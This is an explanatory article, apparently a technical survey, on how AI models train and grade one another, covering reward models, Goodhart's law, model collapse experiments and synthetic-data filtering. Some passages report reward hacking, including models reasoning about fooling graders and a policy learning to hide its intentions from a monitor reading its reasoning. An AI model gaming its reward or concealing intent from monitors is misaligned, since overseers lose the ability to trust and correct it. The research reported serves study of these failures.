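# When one AI model trains or tunes another: reward hacking, co-adaptation and model collapse

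## The ways one model trains or tunes another

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Until a few years ago, developers trained these models mostly on documents people had written and answers people had written or ranked. Other models now do much of this work. They write training examples, grade answers, set exercises, rewrite instructions and choose the settings for training runs. This is cheap and often works well, but it also gives mistakes a new way to spread, because an error in one model can become part of what the next model is trained to do.

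### Weights, prompts and settings

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine which token it will probably produce next, and training adjusts them. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of documents, and each wrong guess shifts the weights a little. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

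That further training takes two main forms. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on prompts paired with example answers and learns to reproduce the answers token by token. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model being trained in RL is called the *policy*.

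A *prompt* is the text a model receives when someone uses it. Changing the prompt changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. *Hyperparameters* are settings that developers fix before a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers have little theory to guide their choice, so they try several values. According to the account that Lambert reproduces, the research institute Ai2 tried four learning rates for one stage of training its Olmo 3 32B Think model, running each on 256 processors for 36 hours.

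### Five channels

In the most familiar method, one model writes training examples and another is fine-tuned on them. These examples are called *synthetic data*, and when a stronger model writes them for a weaker one, the practice is called *distillation*. Synthetic datasets have grown quickly. Alpaca, a well-known one from 2023, held about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, held about 10 billion.

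A second way to train a model is to have another model score what it writes and use the scores as rewards. Much of the appeal is that this costs less than human judgment. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison of two answers costs a dollar or more, while a comparison by a leading AI model costs under a cent.

A model can also set the problems another model trains on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes self-play systems such as R-Zero, in which one copy of a model poses problems near the limit of what another copy can solve, with no human-written tasks. In a fourth method, a *prompt optimiser*, usually itself a language model, rewrites another model's instructions and keeps whichever version scores best.

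In the last channel, a model does the work of a training engineer by choosing data and settings, such as what goes into a dataset or which learning rate to use. Chen and colleagues mention DataEvolver, a system that revises how a model's training data is prepared.

The effect of an error depends on whether it is in a training example or a reward. The model being trained copies a faulty example more or less as it stands. With a faulty reward, it searches for answers that score well and may end up with ones that nobody wrote or thought to guard against.

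### From a score to an update

Two kinds of model hand out rewards. A *reward model* learns from comparisons. People (or another model) pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until it gives the preferred answer the higher number. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the probability that answer 1 wins:

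$$P(\text{answer 1 wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Only the difference counts.

A *judge* is a language model with a prompt that explains how to grade. It is easy to set up because it needs no special training. Chen and colleagues cite an early test in which judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. They also cite known biases towards answers in a certain position, long answers, and the judge's own answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI feedback is less noisy than human feedback but more biased. A judge grades more consistently than a group of human raters, but it also repeats the same mistakes more consistently.

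Whatever the source, the score that training actually raises is the *proxy reward*, because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. The policy then needs a rule for turning scores into updates. A common one, especially for training models to reason, is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and the answers receive scores $r_1$ to $r_G$. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

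$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A positive advantage makes every token of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. In *DeepSeekMath* the groups had 64 answers, and training raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of school arithmetic problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

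Each answer is compared only with the other answers in its group, so even a bad answer gets a positive advantage if it scores above the group average. If every answer scores the same, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This problem grows as the policy improves, according to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026). Because the formula divides by the spread of the group's scores, a small but consistent difference in scores can produce as strong a training signal as a large one.

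Most RL recipes that use human feedback also include a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before RL. Training then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]$$

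Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to an answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the reference copy's probability for it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference copy. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows fast when the policy often writes things that the reference copy would almost never write.

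The penalty is optional. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematical agents, omits it to encourage exploration. The penalty is also imprecise, because it measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy can take on a flattering tone with very little increase in KL.

### Goodhart's law

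The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine learning uses many such measures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing tests as a stand-in for working code.

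Suppose a judge scores answers out of ten, accurately except that it adds one point for a confident tone. The policy writes four answers. Two deserve a 7 and two deserve a 6, and in each pair one is confident and one is hedged. The answers score 8, 7, 7 and 6, which gives advantages of roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The weaker confident answer wrongly ties with the better hedged one, but the update still favours quality as much as it favours tone.

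Later in training, all four answers deserve a 7, but two still sound confident, so the scores are 8, 8, 7 and 7. The advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the training signal comes entirely from tone. If an honest answer needs a caveat worth half a point, and dropping the caveat makes the answer sound confident, its true worth falls from 7 to 6.5 while its score rises from 7 to 7.5, so training will teach the model to drop the caveat.

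If the judge's error had been random, it would have favoured confidence on one question and hedging on the next, and the effects on the trained model would mostly have cancelled. A constant error favours the same trait every time, so selection shifts the model towards that trait. The low noise of AI feedback therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit.

The harm from optimising a flawed measure depends on how large its errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$. If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting on $M$ gives only a weak form of the law. If huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, and more common than comparably huge values of the goal, the law can take a strong form, in which a higher measure goes with a lower goal among the highest-scoring items. That analysis assumed the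 error was independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption and found that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when extreme values of both are very rare, though they also constructed a case with heavier-tailed errors in which over-optimisation occurs. By this standard, a one-point bonus for tone is a mild flaw, much less serious than a reward model giving top marks to a string of odd tokens.

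*Embedded Agency* (2019) separates four ways a proxy can fail to track its goal. The proxy may correlate imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. Hard optimisation may leave the range in which the correlation held, with no sign of this under weaker optimisation. The proxy may share a cause with the goal without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers happen to be long, so the reward model learns to favour length and the policy writes long answers that lack the information. The policy may also actively manipulate the proxy. The 2022 paper considered the models of its day too weak for that, but by 2026 Rogero could cite evaluations in which models reasoned explicitly about fooling the grader.

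### Collapse, reward hacking and co-adaptation

*Model collapse* is the gradual loss of accuracy and of uncommon facts and styles when models train repeatedly on text that models wrote. Small mistakes accumulate with each generation, and no reward is required for this to happen. Lambert associates collapse mainly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and considers it largely avoidable with human data, varied teachers and good filters. Chen and colleagues agree that no practical system has to run without outside data, but add that nobody has established how much is needed.

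*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without doing the intended task better. A stricter definition, which Wang and colleagues also cite, requires the true reward to fall. The looser definition is more useful in practice, because a score that rises while quality stays flat is already a warning sign. Reward hacking is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model scores worse on new questions than on its training questions by the same measure, whereas a policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new questions because the measure itself is flawed.

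In *co-adaptation*, two models both change, coming to fit each other while moving away from the outside standard. In the invented example, developers might retrain the judge on the policy's recent top-scoring answers, nearly all of them confident by then, and the one-point bonus could grow to two. Wang and colleagues describe policies and evaluators that converge on shared blind spots, but they use the term broadly. In one of their clearest examples, only the policy was learning, and it learned to hide its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

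*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) gives a cleaner, though purely mathematical, illustration. A policy reads from a bank of written skills, and selection keeps the skills that help the current policy. The policy can rely on a skill's meaning or on its wording. As the policy and the skill bank evolve together, the policy's score rises, and so does its *fragility*, the performance it loses when someone rewords the skills without changing their meaning. A policy that ignores wording has no fragility. The paper proves that the same process can improve a policy's score and make it more dependent on wording, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens in real systems.

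### One-way and two-way loops

In a one-way loop, one model changes while the other, which may be a teacher, a reward model or a judge, stays frozen. In a two-way loop, both change. With a frozen judge, an 8 means the same thing throughout training, so researchers can plot the scores against human ratings and see whether the two diverge. If the judge is also learning, a higher average score may reflect better answers, a more lenient judge, or both.

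There is still good reason to update both models, because a reward model learns from an earlier policy's answers, and as the policy improves it writes answers unlike any of those. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) therefore alternates between training the policy on the reward model's scores and training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs, with no new human labels. *DeepSeekMath* includes an iterative version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% older data. That version also resets the reference copy to the current policy at the start of each round, so the KL penalty doesn't count drift from earlier rounds.

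*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains a single small set of added weights both to write code and to grade it, so training the grader also changes the model that writes the code. The central risk it identifies is that training reward may rise while performance on unseen problems stays flat or drops. To watch for this, it tracks the trained model's KL divergence from the original pretrained model, which stays frozen.

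Much of the evidence concerns one-way loops. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator. These results may not hold when the evaluator is also retrained, since retraining could either repair its blind spot or deepen it.

An analysis of any of these loops should first establish what changes (the policy's weights, the judge's weights, the data or a prompt), what stays fixed, and which outside standard measures the drift. The best standard is an *external check*, a test whose result the models in the loop cannot alter. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers highest, then running the code, then learned judges, and last a model's own confidence. Even code that passes every test can be wrong. In the confident-tone example, the judge's average score would rise throughout, and people would have to mark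 a hidden set of answers for accuracy to notice that the caveats had gone.

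## Retraining models on text that models wrote

Model collapse requires only a chain of models, each trained on text written by the one before. A model's weights don't change while it writes, so the drift appears between generations. Researchers disagree about how likely collapse is outside experiments, partly because they use the term for several different things.

### How rare things disappear

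Suppose a model learns the frequencies in its training data exactly, and one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease. The model writes 2,000 new documents, which become the next model's training data. About two should mention the disease, but there is a 14% chance that none do, and then neither the next model nor any later one can learn that the disease exists. If four documents mention it instead, the next model treats the disease as twice as common as it is, and the frequency continues to drift at random in later generations. The frequencies of common topics drift too, but they have to fall much further before those topics disappear.

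*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes what happens when an idealised language model is retrained repeatedly on model-written text with no outside data. All the probability eventually ends up on a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its share of the probability at the start. The same mathematics describes how a gene variant can take over a small population by luck alone.

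Real models add errors of their own. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the best version it could represent. The usual ways of generating text add a further bias, because they pick probable words more often than the model's probabilities call for. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForTIFAI* that, with these methods, even a perfect model would write text with too many common cases.

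A teacher model can pass a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, to a student model through data unrelated to that trait. This differs from collapse because it can happen in a single round and does not necessarily make the student worse.

### The variance of a bell curve

A bell curve makes the sampling error easy to calculate. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_0^2$, where variance measures how spread out the values are. Each "model" is just a bell curve fitted to $n$ values that the previous one produced. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

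$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar x)^2$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the sample. This estimate is slightly too small, because $\bar x$ comes from the same values and so sits closer to them than the true centre does. The expected sum of squares is $(n-1)\sigma^2$ instead of $n\sigma^2$, so each generation keeps a fraction $1 - 1/n$ of the variance on average. After $t$ generations,

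$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

After 100 generations with 100 samples each, about 37% of the variance is left on average. With 10,000 samples per generation, 99% is left. A few lucky chains raise the average, so a typical chain with 100 samples per generation keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$. This slows the narrowing of individual chains but does not stop it. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and the product of many such factors tends towards zero (1.5 and 0.5 average one, but their product is 0.75). After 100 generations of 100 samples, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its original variance, while a few very wide chains keep the average at $\sigma_0^2$. The centre of the curve also moves, typically by about one original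 standard deviation.

### Replacing old data and adding to it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made model collapse famous. The team found that the tails of the original distribution, its rare cases, disappeared in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. For the language experiments, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model by the standards of the time, on Wikipedia articles. Each generation continued passages from the training set to make a new dataset of the same size, and the next generation trained on that dataset. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

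Those chains kept none of the original articles. In a second set of runs, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This suggested that how the old data was treated mattered a great deal, though the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the runs without original data made five passes over the data and the runs with it made ten.

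In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the training data with model output at each generation against adding that output to the existing data. Small language models, image models and models of molecules got worse when the data were replaced but stayed stable when the data accumulated. The team also proved this difference for linear regression, and the simpler problem of estimating an average shows why it occurs.

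Let $\theta_t$ be the estimate after generation $t$. Each generation produces a batch of values centred on the last estimate, but the batch average misses that centre by a random error $e_t$ with variance $s^2$. If each batch replaces the one before, then

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + e_t$$

and after $t$ generations the errors have added up to a variance of $t s^2$, which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the new batch is only a fraction $1/t$ of the pile, so

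$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{t}, \qquad \text{error} = s^2\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,s^2 \approx 1.64\,s^2$$

The later batches still carry errors, but each moves the estimate less than the one before. After 100 generations, the expected squared error is $100s^2$ with replacement and $1.63s^2$ with accumulation. With 100 batches of real data, it would be $0.01s^2$. Accumulation limits the damage, but the synthetic batches add no information about the real world.

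Adding new real data in each generation also limits the damage. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of each generation's data is synthetic, the rest is fresh real data, and nothing else carries over. The error then settles at $s^2/(1-\lambda^2)$, which is about $5.3s^2$ when 90% of the data are synthetic.

Training on all the accumulated data takes more computing with every generation. *Collapse or Thrive* (2025) tested a compromise in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each generation trains on a fixed-size subset. Performance got worse slowly, without the runaway decline seen when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data.

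### What counts as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) seems to contradict these findings. In its regression analysis, a training set that is only 1% synthetic can cause collapse, and making the dataset larger doesn't help. Larger models can make the problem worse, though very large ones may reduce it.

The estimate of an average helps here as well. Suppose 1% of the values come from a source whose centre is off by one standard deviation. With $n$ values, the expected squared error is roughly

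$$\frac{1}{n} + (0.01)^2$$

With a thousand values, the second term hardly matters. With a million, the error is about a hundred times what clean data would give, and adding more data in the same proportions will never bring it below 0.0001. *Strong Model Collapse* would call this estimate collapsed, because more data no longer improves it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would call it stable, because the error isn't growing. The estimate would also be accurate enough for many purposes.

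The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this confusion. It found eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). It also criticised experiments that discard all real data, since developers have no reason to do that. A more realistic experiment would keep real data in the mix while the total amount of data grows and the real share falls.

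The objection is strong against forecasts that future models will decay into nonsense. It is weaker against the result about a 1% synthetic share, because a developer might actually collect a similar mixture. The size of the resulting error depends on how wrong the synthetic 1% is, which a theorem can't determine.

### How fast diversity goes

Sampling error alone should narrow a model's output slowly, but laboratory experiments have reported repeated phrases within ten generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one kind of rapid narrowing to a setting in the text-generation software.

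A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers from a generator that starts from a *seed*. The same seed always gives the same numbers. When researchers set one seed for a whole batch in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, every prompt gets the same random numbers. These numbers favor the same words at the same positions, so those words turn up there in unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on the texts makes the favored words more likely. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same words are chosen again, with a larger advantage over the alternatives.

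Liu and Han separated the sharing of random numbers within a batch from their return in the next generation. They measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that occur only once in a sample of the output. For StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, the values changed as follows over three generations:

| | Same random numbers every generation | New random numbers every generation |
|---|---|---|
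| **All prompts share them** | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.981 → 0.955 |
| **Each prompt has its own** | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |

Rapid loss occurred only when both conditions were present. By the third generation, a single phrase appeared in every text from the worst chain. When the researchers gave each prompt its own random seed again, the phrase still appeared in 46% of texts, so training had built it into the weights. The effect also depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely words. At a lower temperature, which makes those words rarer, the chains with repeated seeds did no worse than the others.

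Even with the seeds fixed, three of eight models became incoherent within three generations of self-training. The other five drifted slowly, roughly as theory predicts. One of the incoherent models, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts. Its diversity score stayed near 1 throughout, because incoherent text rarely repeats. Most of these chains ran only once, on models of one to four billion parameters, but the seed effect appeared in models from five families.

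Liu and Han also examined the data released with *Collapse or Thrive*. The paper's script sent 64 identical prompts at a time with one shared seed. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. The audit doesn't show how much this affected the published results, and nobody has yet checked how many other reports of fast collapse have the same cause.

### Bias can grow before general ability falls

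A model can lose accuracy for some groups of people while its overall scores still look good. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* with a model of half a billion parameters and 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. Their main measure compares how often the model picks the right profession for men and for women, and a higher score means a larger gap.

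The researchers first trained the model on the human-written biographies. Then they had it complete each biography from its first 30 tokens, trained it on the results and repeated the process five times, so roughly half of each training text was still human-written. The gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model's errors followed existing stereotypes, and recognition shifted towards women for nurses and towards men for professors.

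The evidence is mixed for Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear. They point out that *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap grew. But they measured it on each round's training data, so the improvement may mean only that the data had become easier to predict. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had already dropped from 42% to about 36% by the third round, before the largest jump in the gap.

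A variant in which every round started again from the original weights, instead of continuing to train the previous model, supports their claim better. Exam accuracy fell by only three to five points over five rounds, yet the gap still rose to about 18 or 19. In another variant, the continuously trained model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gap first widened to 18.8 and then shrank to 13.5, nearly its starting value. This was hardly an improvement, because by then the model was choosing the right profession much less often overall and doing no better than chance on the exam.

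### Filtering what goes back in

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They can filter out bad examples first, so the filter's quality matters. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared fixed filters with filters that use the model being trained.

In each of five rounds, a code model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. One fixed filter accepted any program that passed Python's compile check, and another rejected programs that were very short or repetitive. In the self-review runs, the model filtered its own programs, keeping either the quarter that were most predictable to it or the quarter it rated most strongly as good.

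A filter changes the training data by reweighting it. If the model writes program $c$ for task $x$ with probability $p(c \mid x)$, and the filter accepts it with probability $r(x,c)$, the next model trains on

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\, r(x,c')}$$

If the filter gives the same acceptance probability to everything the model is likely to write, $r$ cancels and $q$ equals $p$. Even if the filter rejects three quarters of the programs, it then has no effect on what the model learns. This can happen through co-adaptation when a model reviews its own work. The writer and reviewer share one set of weights, so the reviewer changes with the writer and may start to treat the writer's worsening style as normal. Song and colleagues saw signs of this in the model that rated its own code, whose acceptance scores rose while its programs became less correct.

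The final results don't fit that explanation neatly. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each kind of filter, it includes the version that did best on HumanEval+.

| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
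| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting point with every filter. Three of the four models did best on HumanEval+ with self-review, and two did best on MBPP+ with no filter. These results support the warning about retraining on generated code much more strongly than they support a preference for fixed filters.

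The fixed filters were also weak ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and give the wrong answer. Neither fixed filter tested for that. A filter that ran each program against good tests might have done better, and this experiment leaves the question open. (Filters on generated *problems*, which matter when models set each other exercises, face a similar choice between inside and outside checks.)

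Guo and colleagues tried a stronger filter on ordinary text. They ran ten generations of self-training with two seven-billion-parameter models. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether its meaning survived a summary. The relationship between sentence structure and meaning stayed consistent when they kept the best 70% of passages, but not when they kept a random 70%. Without a filter, their measure of this relationship rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. All five of the paper's predictions held, with very large effects, so an independent replication would be valuable.

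Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also argue on theoretical grounds, in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output according to its own confidence, with no outside check. The code experiment's filter for the most predictable programs was of this general kind, and all four models still declined. Filtering by confidence can help only to the extent that confidence correlates with quality, and a model may be very confident in a bad habit it has learned. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites a result by Qiao and colleagues in which filtering speeds up collapse when the selected data are biased.

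### Model-written text on the web

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use as a source of training text. In the July 2026 snapshot, the detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of pages.

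Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The researchers could read a date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web. In the 2026 samples, the rate was about 9% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org, and around 1% for .edu and .gov.

Individual pages are harder to judge than the overall trend. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before AI writing was common, so it wrongly flags some human writing. If that rate still holds, roughly one in eleven of the pages it flagged in July 2026 was written by a person. Pew Research Center checked its results with a second, commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. Agreement was easy because nearly all the pages were clearly written by people. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, the detectors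 scored 0.61.

The web as a whole looks much more like accumulation than replacement, because old pages remain and developers can keep older copies of the archive. But models have to learn about recent events from new pages, and a developer who wants only human text about the past few years may have to discard a third of the candidates without being able to identify exactly which pages AI wrote. Page counts also don't measure what share of a training set is synthetic, since developers select and repeat sources, or whether AI-written pages are worse than human ones.

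### AI-written "human" data

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that people paid to write or grade examples sometimes use AI to do it, so paying for human work doesn't guarantee the data's origin. Cox spoke to three contractors who worked on improving OpenAI's models, and two said that companies had dismissed people for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what looked like a termination letter. Another said it was a common reason for dismissal. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

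These accounts don't show how much of the data was affected. According to an internal document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and those who get caught are presumably the careless ones. AI text in this data is still a more serious problem than the same amount on the web, because developers rely on the data to correct their models. If a contractor asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the chatbot's preference is recorded as the contractor's, and a reward model trained on the dataset will learn it as a human preference.

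The employers tell the people who check contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because they consider the tools unreliable. The checkers look instead for repeated words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work.

### Detecting it, or training around it

A detector that often misjudges single documents may still work on a large collection, where its errors partly average out. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) built *SynthSentry* on that idea. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences occur, and how much three small language models disagree about which texts are surprising. The models tend to disagree less about machine-written text. *SynthSentry* then calculates how far these measurements are from those of human text written before chatbots became common.

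The method ranked collections by how contaminated they were, even when the text came from types of model the researchers had not used to build it. But a simple cutoff flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, so the team had to calibrate more carefully for each kind of text, since legal and medical writing is naturally repetitive.

Finding synthetic text is useful only if removing it improves the model, and a small fine-tuning test did not show this. Contamination had not reduced accuracy in that test, so there was no loss for removal to reverse. Removing more text than was synthetic risked harming the model. The synthetic text came from only one round of generation, so the test can't show what would happen over many rounds.

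Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues change the training rule instead of sorting the data. A model normally learns from every token, but their rule, *truncated cross-entropy*, ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. They had found that a fine-tuned model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself, so skipping the confident tokens weakens that text's influence and leaves more of the training to rarer words.

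They tested the rule over six stages. At each stage the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the team added a new portion of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. Models trained with the new rule could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026), a news story, appears to cover the same work, since it describes a paper in *npj Artificial Intelligence* with the same training rule and the same figure.

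The threshold has to be chosen carefully. In a bell-curve simulation, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. The evidence for the underlying signal also comes from a model processing its own text, while the web contains text from many models. The rule doesn't check facts either, so it would let through a false statement in unusual words, and the model would learn from it.

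Truncated cross-entropy is also in tension with the proposal of Fu and colleagues. It ignores a model's most confident predictions, while they would keep the output a model is most confident about. Their approach aims to remove errors and truncated cross-entropy aims to preserve variety, and a method that does well at one may do badly at the other. Rules like truncated cross-entropy can also affect a model's confidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* found that a related training rule, the focal loss, left self-trained models less confident than their accuracy justified, though adjusting a single temperature setting corrected most of the error.

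## Optimising a model against a learned reward

When models retrain on generated text, their errors drift in no particular direction. Reinforcement learning instead pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. In the standard setup, the reward model is frozen, so training changes only the policy.

### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model usually begins as a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. For each pair of answers, training lowers the loss

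$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ the score of the other. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two.

This loss is computed only on answers in the dataset, so it does little to constrain the scores of the unfamiliar answers that a policy soon writes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed reward models for reasoning tasks in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and found that many lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format changes. High accuracy on held-out comparisons also may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

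### Replacing human comparisons with a model's

The comparisons don't have to come from people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harmfulness. People supplied a list of 16 principles, a few worked examples, and the usual comparisons for helpfulness.

In the method's first stage, a helpful model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its own answers in light of a principle, and rewrote them. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. A feedback model then read each pair with a randomly chosen principle and picked the less harmful answer. The team trained a reward model on these choices, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning against it.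 Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human harm labels.

With too much training, though, the assistants became overly harsh or added boilerplate comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to hostile prompts. One assistant correctly rejected a question's racist premise, then told the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The reward model presumably scored such sentences highly in nearly all answers because they are harmless in any one of them.

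Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They reworded some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and found that using all 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it put nearly all its probability on one answer, so they clamped the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%.

The loss function suggests why clamping helps. If a label gives probability $q$ to one answer, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores that answer $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ points above the other. This gap is 4.6 points for a label of 0.99, but only 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Clamped labels therefore stop the reward model from learning huge bonuses for a trait. The team judged these remedies mostly by reading the outputs, so the size of each effect is unknown.

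### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes far more human ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

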